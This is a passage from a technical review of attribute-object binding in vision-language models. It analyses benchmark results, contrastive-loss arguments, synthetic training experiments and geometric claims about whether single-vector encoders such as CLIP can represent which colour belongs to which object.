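The total mostly measures something other than binding, because only 350 of the 1,776 edits are swaps. The others change what is in the picture, so a model could pass them by noticing a new colour or action. The encoders almost never pass when an object appears or disappears, which suggests that they have trouble registering small changes in busy pictures. CompoSET's scenes contain about 21 detectable objects on average, compared with 6 in BiVLC. Delisle and Perona conclude that earlier progress on such tests was probably an artefact of uncontrolled images, but the drop from 49.5% to 13.9% could equally come from smaller changes in fuller scenes.

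Comparing colour changes with colour swaps gives much better evidence about binding, because both occur in the same 80 scenes. Across the 22 encoders, the group score for changing one colour ranges from 17.2% to 52.4%. For swapping two colours, it is at most 5.8% in 21 of them. The exception is DreamLIP, which scores 18.6%. Delisle and Perona take this as a sign of some binding, but the confidence interval, 14.3% to 22.9%, includes the chance level.

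NegCLIP scored 7.0%, up from 4.4% for CLIP B/32, the model it started from. The extra training helped mainly with noticing a changed colour, where the score rose from 20.4% to 30.6%. The score for swapped colours rose by one point, which is within the margin of error. Delisle and Perona conclude that training on wrong captions does not carry over to changed images, but they compare NegCLIP with a CLIP model that scored 7.8% and has smaller patches and different training data, rather than with the model it started from.

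Longer captions, in which the edited phrase is a small part of the text, made the task slightly harder for most encoders. SigLIP-2's score fell from 14.6% with the short captions to 12.4% with the long ones. DreamLIP's score stayed at about 13% to 14%.

### What a score below chance means

The arithmetic of the group score doesn't support Delisle and Perona's claim that swap scores far below 16.7% mean that "encoders systematically prefer the wrong assignment rather than guess".

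To pass, both right scores must exceed both wrong ones, so the right scores must also have the larger sum: *s*₁₁ + *s*₂₂ > *s*₁₂ + *s*₂₁. Suppose a model's score is just a term for the caption plus a term for the image, regardless of how well the two match. Caption 1 might contribute 0.30 and caption 2 0.25, while image 1 adds nothing and image 2 adds 0.02. The right pairings then score 0.30 and 0.27, and the wrong ones 0.32 and 0.25. Both sums are 0.57, and the two sums would be equal whatever the terms were. This model therefore never passes an item and has a group score of 0%, although its scores don't favor wrong assignments.

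Real models fall between this case and random scores. Any four scores can be split into an average *m*, a caption bias *p*, an image bias *q* and a matching term *r*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
s_{11} &= m + p + q + r, & s_{12} &= m + p - q - r, \\
s_{21} &= m - p + q - r, & s_{22} &= m - p - q + r
\end{aligned}
$$

After these substitutions, an item passes the text score when *r* is greater than |*p*|, the image score when *r* is greater than |*q*|, and the group score when *r* is greater than both. A binding signal makes *r* positive more often than negative, and a preference for the wrong assignment does the reverse. With no signal, *r* is positive half the time, but an item still passes only if *r* is larger than the relevant biases.

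If the biases *p* and *q* and the matching term *r* are independent and normally distributed around zero with the same spread, the group score is one in six, the usual chance level. It drops to 6.4% if the biases vary twice as much as *r*, and to 3.2% if they vary three times as much. The colour-swap scores of 21 encoders, all at or below 5.8%, are about what a model with no binding signal would get if its biases varied at least twice as much as its matching term.

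Delisle and Perona found a large bias of this kind when they examined What's Up, an earlier benchmark of pairs of objects in different positions. CLIP B/32 chose correctly 92.2% of the time when the right caption said "on" and the wrong one "under", but 22.3% of the time when "under" was right. It was correct 90.7% of the time for "left of" and 11.2% for "right of", and no left-right pair passed the group test. The model scores one word of each pair higher almost regardless of the picture. Delisle and Perona described this as a fixed bias, but did not apply the same reasoning to the swaps in CompoSET.

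Biases towards an image can be just as strong. Delisle and Perona scored captions for some generative models by how probable the model found the caption given the image. With this method, Qwen2-VL-7B had a text score of 36.5% on CompoSET and an image score of 0.5%. A caption's probability varies between images for reasons unrelated to how well it describes them, so comparisons across images are unreliable.

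For dual encoders, near-identical images make the problem worse. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the vectors of the two captions and *v*₁ and *v*₂ those of the images. With scores given by their products, the caption bias and the matching term are

$$
p = \tfrac{1}{4}(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(v_1 + v_2), \qquad r = \tfrac{1}{4}(u_1 - u_2)\cdot(v_1 - v_2)
$$

The matching term depends on *v*₁ − *v*₂ and the caption bias on *v*₁ + *v*₂, and both contain the same caption difference. In CompoSET, the two images of a pair have a cosine of 0.986 in CLIP's image space, so *v*₁ − *v*₂ is about 0.17 long and *v*₁ + *v*₂ about 2 long. For two unrelated CompoSET scenes, with a cosine of 0.609, the lengths are 0.88 and 1.79. Nearly identical images therefore shrink the matching term while the caption bias keeps its size. The close similarity between paired images makes CompoSET informative, but it also pushes scores below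 16.7%, whether or not there is a binding signal.

The encoders still fail as search tools. Someone looking for a picture of a red tin beside a blue bottle gets the wrong result whether the model has no signal about which attribute goes with which object or reliably prefers the wrong assignment. But reversing the second kind of model's answers would give the right assignment, while a missing signal has to come from somewhere else. Counting the items on which *s*₁₁ + *s*₂₂ exceeds *s*₁₂ + *s*₂₁ distinguishes the two cases. About half means no signal, and clearly less than half means a preference for wrong assignments.

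### Generative models on the same kind of test

Delisle and Perona also tested three commercial models on 200 CompoSET items. These models cannot return a similarity score, so they answered four two-choice questions per item, two about captions and two about images. The group score was 42.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With 200 items, the margin of error on Sonnet's score is about 7 points.

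The models' answers depended partly on the order of the options. When choosing between images, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 76.5% of the time when the correct image came first and 30.0% when it came second. Haiku 4.5 favoured the second option. Delisle and Perona therefore asked each question in both orders and averaged the results, which prevents a position bias from raising the score but doesn't remove the errors it causes. The models were better at choosing between captions than between nearly identical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a text score of 64.5% and an image score of 16.0%, and Sonnet 4.6 had 71.5% and 47.0%.

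The 16.7% chance level does not apply to these results. It is for cases where both tests use the same four scores, but here the model makes four separate choices. A model that guessed each time would get all four right in 1 of 16 cases, or 6.25%. So 12.0% and 13.0% may be somewhat better than guessing, although still poor. Sonnet 4.6 may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the captions.

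All three are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The scores also combine all kinds of edits, so we can't tell from Sonnet 4.6's group score of 42.5% how often it got a swap right.

Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) tested swaps separately in *Auto-Comp*, with smaller open models. Their program combines objects with colours or positions, writes a caption, has an image generator draw it, and discards pictures that fail automatic checks. In the Swap test, the wrong captions rearrange the same colours among the same objects, which gives one wrong caption for two objects and five for three. In the Confusion test, the wrong captions may also repeat objects or colours, as in "a red cube and a red sphere" for a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere. That gives 15 wrong captions for two objects and 728 for three.

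The table shows the percentage of times models chose the right caption for coloured objects on a white background. In the three-object Confusion test, people saw at most 50 options.

| | Two objects, Swap | Two objects, Confusion | Three objects, Swap | Three objects, Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0 | 6.3 | 16.7 | 0.1 |
| CLIP B/32 (OpenCLIP) | 55.2 | 34.3 | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| SigLIP 2 Giant | 74.0 | 54.3 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
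| Gemma-3-12B | 88.3 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9 | 66.0 | 89.8 | 31.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 90.3 | 74.8 | 82.5 | 39.8 |
| People | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 96.0 |

The dual encoders do show some binding here. SigLIP 2 Giant scores well above 50% on two objects, which would be impossible without any binding signal, because a preference for certain captions helps on some items and hurts on others. Gemma-3-12B did no better than chance when choosing captions without the picture, so the wording alone did not reveal the answers. With three objects, the dual encoders fall to chance, while the generative models hardly drop.

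The generative models were weaker on position. On the Swap test with a white background, they scored between 79.0% and 83.2% with two objects and between 41.2% and 55.4% with three. Realistic backgrounds raised these scores but generally lowered the models' Confusion scores for colour. Sbrolli and colleagues attribute the gain to cues about layout and the loss to other colours in the scene.

They also argue that the collapse on the Confusion test shows a deeper failure of the image encoder to bind repeated attributes. The number of options alone could explain part of the fall, since a model that occasionally rates a wrong caption too highly will do so more often among 728 than among five. People had no such trouble, but they were tested with three objects and so had fewer options to reject. Taken literally, the recipe for the wrong captions combines every arrangement of objects with every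 arrangement of colours, so for a red cube and a blue sphere it includes "a blue sphere and a red cube", which is true. The human score of 97.5% suggests that the test excludes such captions or gives credit for them. If it does neither, some of the answers counted as errors are correct.

The high Swap scores, 82.5% to 89.8%, need a downward correction because the test includes only pictures whose colours Gemma-3-12B had already identified correctly. Gemma-3-12B is a generative model and was itself one of the models tested. Of the three-object colour scenes on a white background, 3.1% passed all the checks.

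### Parts alone and parts in a sentence

A wrong answer on any of these tests can mean that the model never recognised a part, or that it recognised the part but lost it in the full caption. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues separated these two causes in *Where Does Composition Break?* (September 2026). They wrote captions for photographs with detailed annotations, each caption containing 2 to 12 parts, where a part is an object, an attribute or a relation. For each part, they made a wrong version of the full caption by replacing only that part, then made the same replacement in a short sentence about the part alone. If the photograph shows a sofa, for example, the model might have to choose between a short sentence mentioning a sofa and one mentioning a chair, and also between two full captions that differ only in that word.

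Recognition is the accuracy on the short sentences. The integration gap is the share of that accuracy that disappears in the full caption:

$$
\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy in full captions}}{\text{accuracy on single parts}}
$$

CLIP B/32 had a recognition score of 69.5%, where chance is 50%, and an integration gap of 2.28%. The full caption therefore lowered its score by about 1.6 percentage points, while its score on the short sentences alone was already 30 points below perfect. Generative models had much higher recognition scores, 89.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 90.4% for Qwen3.5-2B, with integration gaps of 0.18% and 1.55% respectively.

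Gandhi and colleagues also tested versions of CLIP with extra training in composition. All of them improved on SugarCrepe, but for different reasons. CE-CLIP, which is trained on wrong captions, gained the most, from 81.0% to 87.0%, but its integration gap widened to 3.72%. NegCLIP gained 4.0 points; its recognition improved, but its gap also widened. MACCO, which learns to fill in masked concepts, gained 3.6 points and cut the gap to 0.43%. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest SugarCrepe score of the 15 models, at 94.7%.

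However, a small integration gap is not evidence of good binding. Gandhi and colleagues removed any replacement word that was already in the photograph's annotations, so the wrong captions name things the annotators did not record in the picture. A model can reject these captions by detecting that the new word matches nothing in the picture. None of them swaps two colours that are both present, unlike CompoSET's colour swaps.

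In a further test with four wrong captions per question, accuracy on attributes fell as a caption gained attributes, and accuracy on objects fell as it gained objects. Adding parts of another type had little effect and sometimes helped. Additional objects affected generative models much less than dual encoders, but additional attributes still lowered the generative models' accuracy. These are correlations across captions. Captions with many attributes can come only from photographs whose annotators recorded many, so differences between the photographs may explain part of the effect.

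## The view that training never requires binding

Dual encoders may fail swap tests because training almost never requires them to distinguish two arrangements of the same things. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) argued this about CLIP and similar models in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, which introduced the ARO benchmark. CLIP scored not far above chance on ARO.

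Contrastive training is a retrieval task in which the model has to find each image's caption among the others in the batch. Suppose one image shows a horse eating grass. To pick out its caption, the model has to detect a horse, grass and eating, but it needs their arrangement only if another caption in the batch has the grass eating the horse. Such captions are rare because web collections cover an enormous range of subjects, and nobody assembled them to include many captions that use the same words differently. The rest of the batch will be about subjects like weddings or parked cars, and a list of concepts is enough to rule those captions out. Neural networks often settle on an easy strategy that lowers the loss, such as ignoring the arrangement here, which researchers call shortcut learning.

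### Retrieval with scrambled words and images

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much retrieval depends on the arrangement of words and image parts. They used the test images of two standard collections, 5,000 from COCO and 1,000 from Flickr30k. In some runs they shuffled the words of every caption, and in others they cut every image into strips or squares and shuffled those. They then ran retrieval as usual on the altered collections and measured how well the models still did.

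The table gives the percentage of images for which the model ranked one of the image's own captions first. A random choice would succeed about once in 5,000 tries on COCO and once in 1,000 on Flickr30k. BLIP is newer than CLIP, and the BLIP versions in the table had been trained further on COCO or Flickr30k.

| | CLIP, COCO | BLIP, COCO | CLIP, Flickr30k | BLIP, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shuffled | 50.3 | 81.4 | 78.4 | 97.2 |
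| Nouns and adjectives shuffled | 42.0 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 91.9 |
| All words shuffled | 34.1 | 69.0 | 58.7 | 90.2 |
| Four image rows shuffled | 40.2 | 69.2 | 68.7 | 90.5 |
| Nine image squares shuffled | 28.4 | 59.4 | 55.9 | 87.5 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses marginal, which is fair for BLIP on Flickr30k but not for CLIP on COCO. Shuffling all the words reduced CLIP's successes on COCO by about a third, and shuffling nine squares of the image reduced them by more than 40%. Some of that loss is unrelated to composition, because cutting a picture into nine squares can cut a dog in half, and CLIP's text encoder was trained on few scrambled sentences.

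Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives is the most informative condition for binding. It turns "remarkable scene with a blue ball behind a green chair" into "green ball with a remarkable chair behind a blue scene", which still reads like a sentence but gives the properties to the wrong things. With captions shuffled this way, CLIP still ranked an image's own caption first for 42.0% of the COCO images. Most of its success therefore doesn't depend on which object has which property, because no other caption in the collection fits the picture better than the shuffled one.

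The experiment tests finished models, so it shows only indirectly what training rewards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite a more direct test from 2021, in which Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on bags of words in place of captions. This did not significantly hurt the models' ability to classify images by matching them with category names. But classification seldom needs binding either, so the result shows that neither the training nor the usual tests would have exposed a failure to bind.

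### The loss with and without a swapped caption

The contrastive loss gives a model only a small incentive to bind attributes to objects. For example, suppose a batch of four pairs includes an image of a red square and a blue circle, and the temperature is 0.07, CLIP's starting value. A bag-of-words model assigns a similarity of 0.3 to both the correct caption and the one with the colours swapped. A binding model assigns 0.3 to the correct caption and 0.1 to the swapped one. Both models assign 0.1 to unrelated captions.

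If the other three captions are unrelated, the image adds the same amount to the loss of both models:

$$
-\log \frac{e^{0.3/0.07}}{e^{0.3/0.07} + 3\,e^{0.1/0.07}} = 0.16
$$

Now replace one unrelated pair with a picture of a blue square and a red circle and its caption. The binding model's loss on the first image stays at 0.16, because it scores the swapped caption like any other wrong one. The bag-of-words model can't separate the two captions, and its loss rises to

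$$
-\log \frac{e^{0.3/0.07}}{2\,e^{0.3/0.07} + 2\,e^{0.1/0.07}} = 0.75
$$

So the binding model's loss is 0.59 lower when the swapped caption is in the batch and no lower when it is absent. If one batch in a thousand contains that caption, the average reduction is 0.0006. Recognising squares slightly better, enough to raise the similarity of the right caption from 0.30 to 0.31, would lower the loss by 0.02 in each ordinary batch, over thirty times as much. Almost any improvement in recognition therefore lowers the loss more than learning to bind does.

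Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proved a general version of this for a simpler loss, in which each image has one wrong caption. The loss is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), where *m* is the margin by which the right caption outscores the wrong one. Take any scoring function *S* and build a blind copy of it, *S̄*, which gives all captions with the same words the average of their scores under *S*. Then

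$$
L(\bar{S}) - L(S) \;\le\; (\pi + \pi_{\text{impl}})\log 2 + e^{-(\Delta - 2R)}
$$

*π* is the share of wrong captions that the trainer deliberately made by swapping, and *π*<sub>impl</sub> is the chance that a random caption has the same words as the right one. *Δ* is the smallest margin of *S* over captions with different words, and *R* is the largest difference between *S*'s scores for captions with the same words.

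The proof has two cases. If the wrong caption has the same words as the right one, the blind copy scores them equally and its loss is log 2, or about 0.69, while the loss of *S* is at least zero. If the words differ, averaging moves each score by at most *R*, so the margin is at least *Δ* − 2*R* and the loss is at most *e*<sup>−(*Δ* − 2*R*)</sup>. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives the bound. In ordinary training *π* is zero, and if one random caption in a million has the same words as the right one, the first term is 0.0000007.

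CLIP compares each image with 32,767 wrong captions rather than one. If one wrong caption in a million were a rearrangement of the correct caption, about 3% of images would have a rearranged caption in their batch, and failing to tell the two apart could raise the average loss by as much as about 0.02. Larger batches should therefore increase the training pressure to bind. Lo lists a proof for the case of many wrong captions as an open problem.

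Lo also showed that a scorer with its binding exactly reversed, which always scores the swapped caption higher, has a loss only about *π* times the average margin above the original's. Without swapped captions in training, the loss is therefore nearly the same whether binding is correct, absent or reversed. A model could come to score wrong assignments above correct ones with almost no increase in loss, although low group scores alone don't prove that any model has done so.

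However, Lo points out that the scorer that minimises the loss exactly does bind, because it uses even the rarest swaps. Training therefore does require binding, but only very weakly, and Lo leaves open which of the nearly equivalent solutions training will find.

### What captions leave out

The shortcut argument concerns which captions share a batch. In *Common Data Properties Limit Object-Attribute Binding in CLIP*, Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025) looked instead at what image-text pairs contain. They couldn't vary this in web data without annotating millions of pairs, so they built a synthetic dataset, MADMAN. Its objects are handwritten digits that vary in colour (seven values), thickness, rotation, size, swelling and fracture, which gives 504 combinations of attributes for each digit. Each image is a 3 × 3 grid with one or two cells filled, and has a caption such as "small yellow 7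 and large blue 4".

On this data they trained small versions of CLIP from scratch, varying four properties:

- how often an image contains two objects;
- how often the caption describes both of them;
- how many attributes the caption gives for each object;
- how often the image has a salient object, meaning one that stands out. In MADMAN this object always sits in the central cell, and the caption always mentions it first.

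They estimated realistic values by annotating 100 image-caption pairs from CC12M, a web collection. About 95% of the images showed several objects, and about 90% had a salient object. Captions mentioned about 60% of the objects and gave an object 0.57 attributes on average.

The test showed a model a picture of two objects and asked it to choose between the true caption and one with a single attribute swapped between the objects. Chance is 50%. Gurung and colleagues counted only pictures in which the model had recognised that attribute on both objects, so recognition failures don't lower the score. The table gives percentage accuracy for colour and the average over the six attributes. The favourable data always has two objects in the image and in the caption, no salient object, and 3.5 attributes per object.

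| Training data | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Favourable, but realistic number of objects in images | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| Favourable, but realistic number of objects in captions | 95.9 | 83.9 |
| Favourable, but realistic number of attributes | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| Favourable, but realistic salience | 55.7 | 57.4 |
| Realistic in all four respects | 50.5 | 51.9 |

Gurung and colleagues emphasise salience, but a realistic number of attributes reduced accuracy slightly more than salience did. When captions rarely give attributes to both objects, the model seldom has anything to confuse. Accuracy fell again when there were more than 3.5 attributes per object. Gurung and colleagues suggest that a long list of attributes identifies a picture by itself, so the model needn't know which attributes belong to which object. Colour was hard to bind in most settings for a similar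 reason. It has more values than any other attribute, so "green" and "6" together rule out most of the batch.

Leaving the second object out of 40% of the captions did not reduce accuracy when the other conditions were favourable. But with only 1.8 attributes per object, accuracy rose as more captions described both objects.

The evidence on salience is weaker than the table suggests. The annotators recorded whether a photograph contained an object that stands out, not whether its caption mentioned that object first. In MADMAN, the salient object is always central and first in the caption. Real captions are less regular, so models may be less likely to learn the shortcut from real data.

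### Larger batches and hard negatives

A larger batch is more likely to contain a near-miss caption by chance. NegCLIP, the training method that Yuksekgonul and colleagues proposed, adds such captions on purpose. Gurung and colleagues tried both larger batches and NegCLIP on their data.

| Training data | Batch size | Vector size | Colour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 16 | 32 | 50.5 | 51.9 |
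| Realistic | 256 | 32 | 51.1 | 52.2 |
| Realistic | 16 | 256 | 50.6 | 53.1 |
| Realistic | 256 | 256 | 54.7 | 59.0 |
| Realistic, with swapped captions | 16 | 32 | 77.1 | 66.9 |
| Realistic, with swapped captions and similar images | 16 | 32 | 72.8 | 69.1 |
| Favourable | 16 | 32 | 94.7 | 82.8 |
| Favourable | 16 | 256 | 88.0 | 84.8 |
| Favourable | 256 | 256 | 100.0 | 99.1 |

Gurung and colleagues conclude that neither larger batches nor larger models enable binding when the data is realistic. That holds for either change alone, but together they raised accuracy to 74.0% on rotation and 65.5% on size, well above chance. On favourable data, with vectors of 256 entries, the larger batch raised accuracy on fracture from 60.2% to 98.2%. The effect of batch size therefore depends on the data, as the shortcut argument would suggest, because a larger batch supplies more near misses only if the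 captions contain details that can be mixed up.

The same reasoning may explain why hard negatives helped less than better data. A trainer can swap two colours only in a caption that mentions both, and such captions are scarce when an object has 0.57 attributes on average. This doesn't show how well the method works on real photographs, but in an experiment on COCO that Lo reports, accuracy on swaps rose only from 62% to 70% as the share of swapped captions rose from none to all.

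The favourable runs also complicate the shortcut argument. If digits and colours occur equally often, another caption has the same two digits with the colours exchanged about once in 2,450 cases. In a batch of 16, fewer than one image in 160 is compared with such a caption, and the other attributes would rarely match as well. Yet the model bound colours with 94.7% accuracy. Apparently a tiny incentive was enough, since with only 33 words the model soon runs out of other ways to lower its loss. Partial overlaps probably helped too, because a caption that mentions only "green 6 and 3" has to be distinguished from every picture of a 6 and a green 3, whatever their other attributes. Lo's bound allows for this, since its last term is small only if captions with different words are easy to reject.

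Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only synthetic data. Photographs differ greatly from digits on a black grid, and 100 annotated pairs is a small number. The trends did hold for combinations of digit and attribute that they withheld from training.

### What the view predicts

If the training signal causes the failure, the same architecture should be able to bind once the signal improves. The favourable runs support this for two objects, since those models still reduced each image and each caption to a single vector. Uselis and colleagues also found that models they trained from scratch learned to bind in new combinations when the training data covered enough combinations.

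If this view is right, large dual encoders trained on more informative captions should also bind better. DreamLIP's detailed captions may explain its lead on the colour swaps in CompoSET, though its score there was not clearly above chance. Sbrolli and colleagues found that models trained with SigLIP's loss, which judges each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch, consistently beat those trained with CLIP's. But the best model trained with SigLIP's loss also used a different dataset, WebLI, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data. However, *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP models performed worse when rewritten, more detailed captions entirely replaced the originals.

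Some errors don't fit bag-of-words behaviour. In the two-object Confusion test of Sbrolli and colleagues, captions with swapped colours accounted for only 46.9% of the errors. Many of the other wrong captions repeat a colour or an object, so a model with a reliable list of concepts could reject them for leaving out something in the picture. Still, at most two of the 15 wrong captions swap the colours, so models chose these far more often, on average, than the others.

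A different objection comes from *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, whose probes recovered which attribute belongs to which object from CLIP's image vectors alone and from its text vectors alone. If training gives no reason to learn binding, it is odd that the vectors contain this information. Defenders of the view can answer that an encoder may preserve information that the matching score never uses.

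### Why it doesn't explain generative models

Generative vision-language models can't take this shortcut, because they learn to predict text rather than match captions. Suppose a model has to produce "a red square and a blue circle". Either object could come first, so even a model that binds perfectly gives "red" a probability of one half. After "a red", the binding model gives "square" a probability of one. A bag-of-words model, which represents only which colours and shapes are present, splits its probability equally between "square" and "circle" and incurs a loss of log 2, or 0.69. Both models can then predict the remaining colour and shape by elimination. The penalty arises whenever a caption describes two objects in this way, even if no swapped caption is present.

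Generative models should therefore bind better than dual encoders, and they did on Sbrolli and colleagues' three-object colour swaps. They still made many more errors on those swaps than people did.

The training data can explain some of these errors. When a caption mentions a yellow banana and green grass, a language model can guess which color goes with which object from the text alone, so binding colors to objects in the image barely improves its predictions. Training rewards binding only when the text doesn't make the pairings predictable, and such pairings are rare in captions that give most objects no attribute.

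Another reply is that generative models inherit the fault from their image encoders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) notes that the encoders in many multimodal language models, often based on CLIP, fail systematically on basic visual patterns. However, generative models usually take the patch tokens as input, not the single vector that CLIP's loss acts on, and some have no separate image encoder.

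## The view that one vector cannot hold a scene

A dual encoder compresses a picture into one vector of a few hundred entries before it compares the picture with any caption, so the same vector has to work for every possible caption. A picture that may or may not contain each of 64 coloured shapes can show 2⁶⁴ different collections of them, and the score has to separate these with one dot product. On this view, training on better captions and harder wrong captions can help only a little, because the pairings of objects and attributes are already lost when the model computes a score. Generative models keep the patch tokens, so they should do better, and on swaps among three objects they did.

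### An argument from geometry

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, put forward the most ambitious version. They asked whether any arrangement of vectors could do what users want from CLIP, even with perfect encoders that could place each image and text wherever they liked. Such an arrangement would have to meet four conditions:

- Content: a picture of a car and a ball matches "car" better than it matches the name of an absent object, and two cars of different colours resemble each other more than a car resembles a ball.
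- Attribute binding: a picture of a red car and a black ball has a different vector from a picture of a black car and a red ball.
- Spatial relations: pictures that differ only in where the objects are have different vectors, and pictures that share a layout resemble each other more than pictures that don't.
- Negation: "not a car" matches a picture of a car worse than other texts do, and two negated texts resemble each other more than the same texts without "not".

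Kang and colleagues argue that a space meeting the content condition can't meet any of the others. They assume that all vectors have length one and that the score is the cosine. They also restrict the world to clearly distinct objects, with no more objects than the vector has entries, and one typical image and one text for each. If no arrangement works under these restrictions, none works in the real world.

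The proof for binding starts with the picture of a car and a ball. Its vector should have a high similarity to the car and the ball and a low similarity to all other objects, so Kang and colleagues look for the unit vector *v* that maximises

$$
v \cdot \text{car} + v \cdot \text{ball} - \sum_{\text{other objects}} v \cdot \text{object} \;=\; v \cdot \Big( 2\,\text{car} + 2\,\text{ball} - \sum_{\text{all objects}} \text{object} \Big)
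$$

If the object vectors are spread about evenly over all directions, the last sum is close to zero, and the best *v* points along car + ball. The vector of a scene is then the sum of its objects' vectors, scaled to length one.

Next comes colour. Since a red car must stay close to other cars, its vector is mostly the car vector plus a small shift. Kang and colleagues assume that the shift points along the text vector for "red" and has the same size for any object that is neither typically red nor typically not red. Suppose that car, ball, red and black are all perpendicular and that nine tenths of the object vector remains. Then a red car is 0.9 car + 0.44 red, which has length one, and a black ball is 0.9 ball + 0.44 black. Adding them gives

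$$
0.9\,\text{car} + 0.9\,\text{ball} + 0.44\,\text{red} + 0.44\,\text{black}
$$

and a black car plus a red ball gives exactly the same. This is the superposition catastrophe again, now derived from what a good matching space supposedly needs.

The proof for negation is similar. If *M* object vectors spread out evenly, any two have a cosine of −1/(*M* − 1), and the best vector for "not a chair" is the chair vector reversed. "Not a chair" then has a cosine of 1/(*M* − 1) with "penguin" and −1/(*M* − 1) with "not a penguin". It is therefore closer to "penguin" than to "not a penguin", although many pictures contain neither a chair nor a penguin. For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues consider a picture whose objects have the same position in the frame as in a second picture and the same left-right order as in a third. In their derivation, any gain in the first picture's similarity to one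 of the other two is an equal loss in its similarity to the other.

### Why the proof doesn't rule out binding

The content condition requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones, and many vectors meet it besides the one that maximises the difference. The assumption about colour is stronger still, because it assumes the result. If red shifts every object's vector by the same amount in the same direction, the sum is the same whichever object is red.

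A six-entry code shows that the conditions on content and binding are compatible. Let the entries stand for car, ball, red car, red ball, black car and black ball, and give the plain object a weight of 2 and the combination a weight of 1. The vectors, before scaling to length one, are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{red car} + \text{black ball} &= (2, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1) \\
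\text{black car} + \text{red ball} &= (2, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0) = (2, 2, 0, 1, 1, 0)
\end{aligned}
$$

The two scene vectors have a cosine of 0.8, so they differ. The vectors for a red car and a black car also have a cosine of 0.8, while those for a red car and a red ball have a cosine of 0, as the content condition requires. The scene vector is still the sum of its object vectors, so summing does not make the two scenes indistinguishable as long as each object's vector encodes its own combination of object and attribute.

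Kang and colleagues tested whether their result holds when the colour assumption is violated. They added random noise to the shifts, and the two arrangements still had a cosine of about 1. But random noise is not a consistent signal for "red car", and the binding condition requires only a cosine below 1.

Lo settled the general question by proving that vectors can satisfy the conditions for binding. A space with 2*k* dimensions can be enough for scenes with *k* basic elements, and random codes of plus and minus ones work efficiently at the sizes of real models. Therefore, no theorem can show that dual encoders are unable to bind regardless of how they are trained.

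Lo did find a trade-off. People may want "a red car and a black ball" to lie close to a text that leaves the pairing open, such as "a car and a ball, one red and one black". If this caption and its swapped version both have a cosine of at least 1 − *δ* with the neutral text, each lies within √(2*δ*) of it. The captions are then at most 2√(2*δ*) apart, and an image's scores for them can differ by no more than that. For a cosine of 0.995 the limit is 0.2, which is still a large gap for a dual encoder, so the limit matters only if the captions are embedded as near-perfect paraphrases.

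Some of CLIP's behaviour looks like crowding. Kang and colleagues found that COCO photographs matched the labels of the objects in them less well as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, a label was about as close to images of random noise as to the photograph. Adding vectors would have this effect. If a scene's vector is the scaled sum of *k* perpendicular object vectors of equal length, its cosine with each one is 1/√*k*, or 0.71 for two objects and 0.35 for eight.

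### What CLIP's text vectors lost in 2023

Captions are also compressed into a single vector. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, measured how much information this loses in encoders that are now several generations old. They wrote 18,100 short texts, from "a cat" to "an orange cat to the left of a dog", and chose the nouns at random so that the combinations could not be guessed. They encoded each text and trained a language model, T5, to reconstruct the text from its vector.

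T5 reproduced 13.2% of texts word for word from a small CLIP's vectors and 28.5% from a larger CLIP's, excluding texts with numbers or negations. For texts such as "an orange cat and a brown dog", it reproduced 17.8% from the small CLIP's vectors and 23.6% from the larger one's, and when it failed it often attached an adjective to the wrong noun. It reproduced 35.6% of these texts from NegCLIP's vectors.

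Exact reproduction is a harsh measure. The small CLIP scored 3.0% on single nouns and 38.2% on single nouns with an adjective, a gap that lost information can't explain, since the phrases with adjectives contain more information. The decoder tended to add details to the plain nouns, for example turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand".

Kamath and colleagues also checked whether the losses matter for matching, using 600 pairs of photographs whose captions differ in one word. When T5 got either caption of a pair wrong, a sign that the text vector had lost the detail, the larger CLIP failed the image test 96% of the time. When T5 got both right, CLIP still failed 59% of the time, so keeping the detail in the text vector isn't enough.

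The same study contains the best evidence against a hard limit. Kamath and colleagues trained another encoder specifically to pack each text into one vector of 1,024 entries, and T5 reproduced 92.9% of the texts from those vectors. So one vector can hold captions of this kind, but CLIP's training didn't produce one that does. Even this encoder soon reached a limit, though, and the text came out garbled when the request was for a penguin on Mars in a spacesuit, walking a robot dog next to Santa Claus.

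### Measuring what the summary token holds

For images, Huang and colleagues supplied the number that the debate had lacked. In terms of uncertainty, their mutual-information measure of binding equals

$$
I(O; Z) = H(O) - H(O \mid Z)
$$

*H*(*O*) is the initial uncertainty about the objects, and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation *Z* is known. The first term follows from how the experimenters generated the scenes. To estimate the second, they trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal vectors as input. Each probe predicts whether one possible object is present, given the vectors and the answers for the objects before it in a fixed order. The sum of the probes' losses can't be smaller than *H*(*O* | *Z*), so weak probes make the information look smaller than it is.

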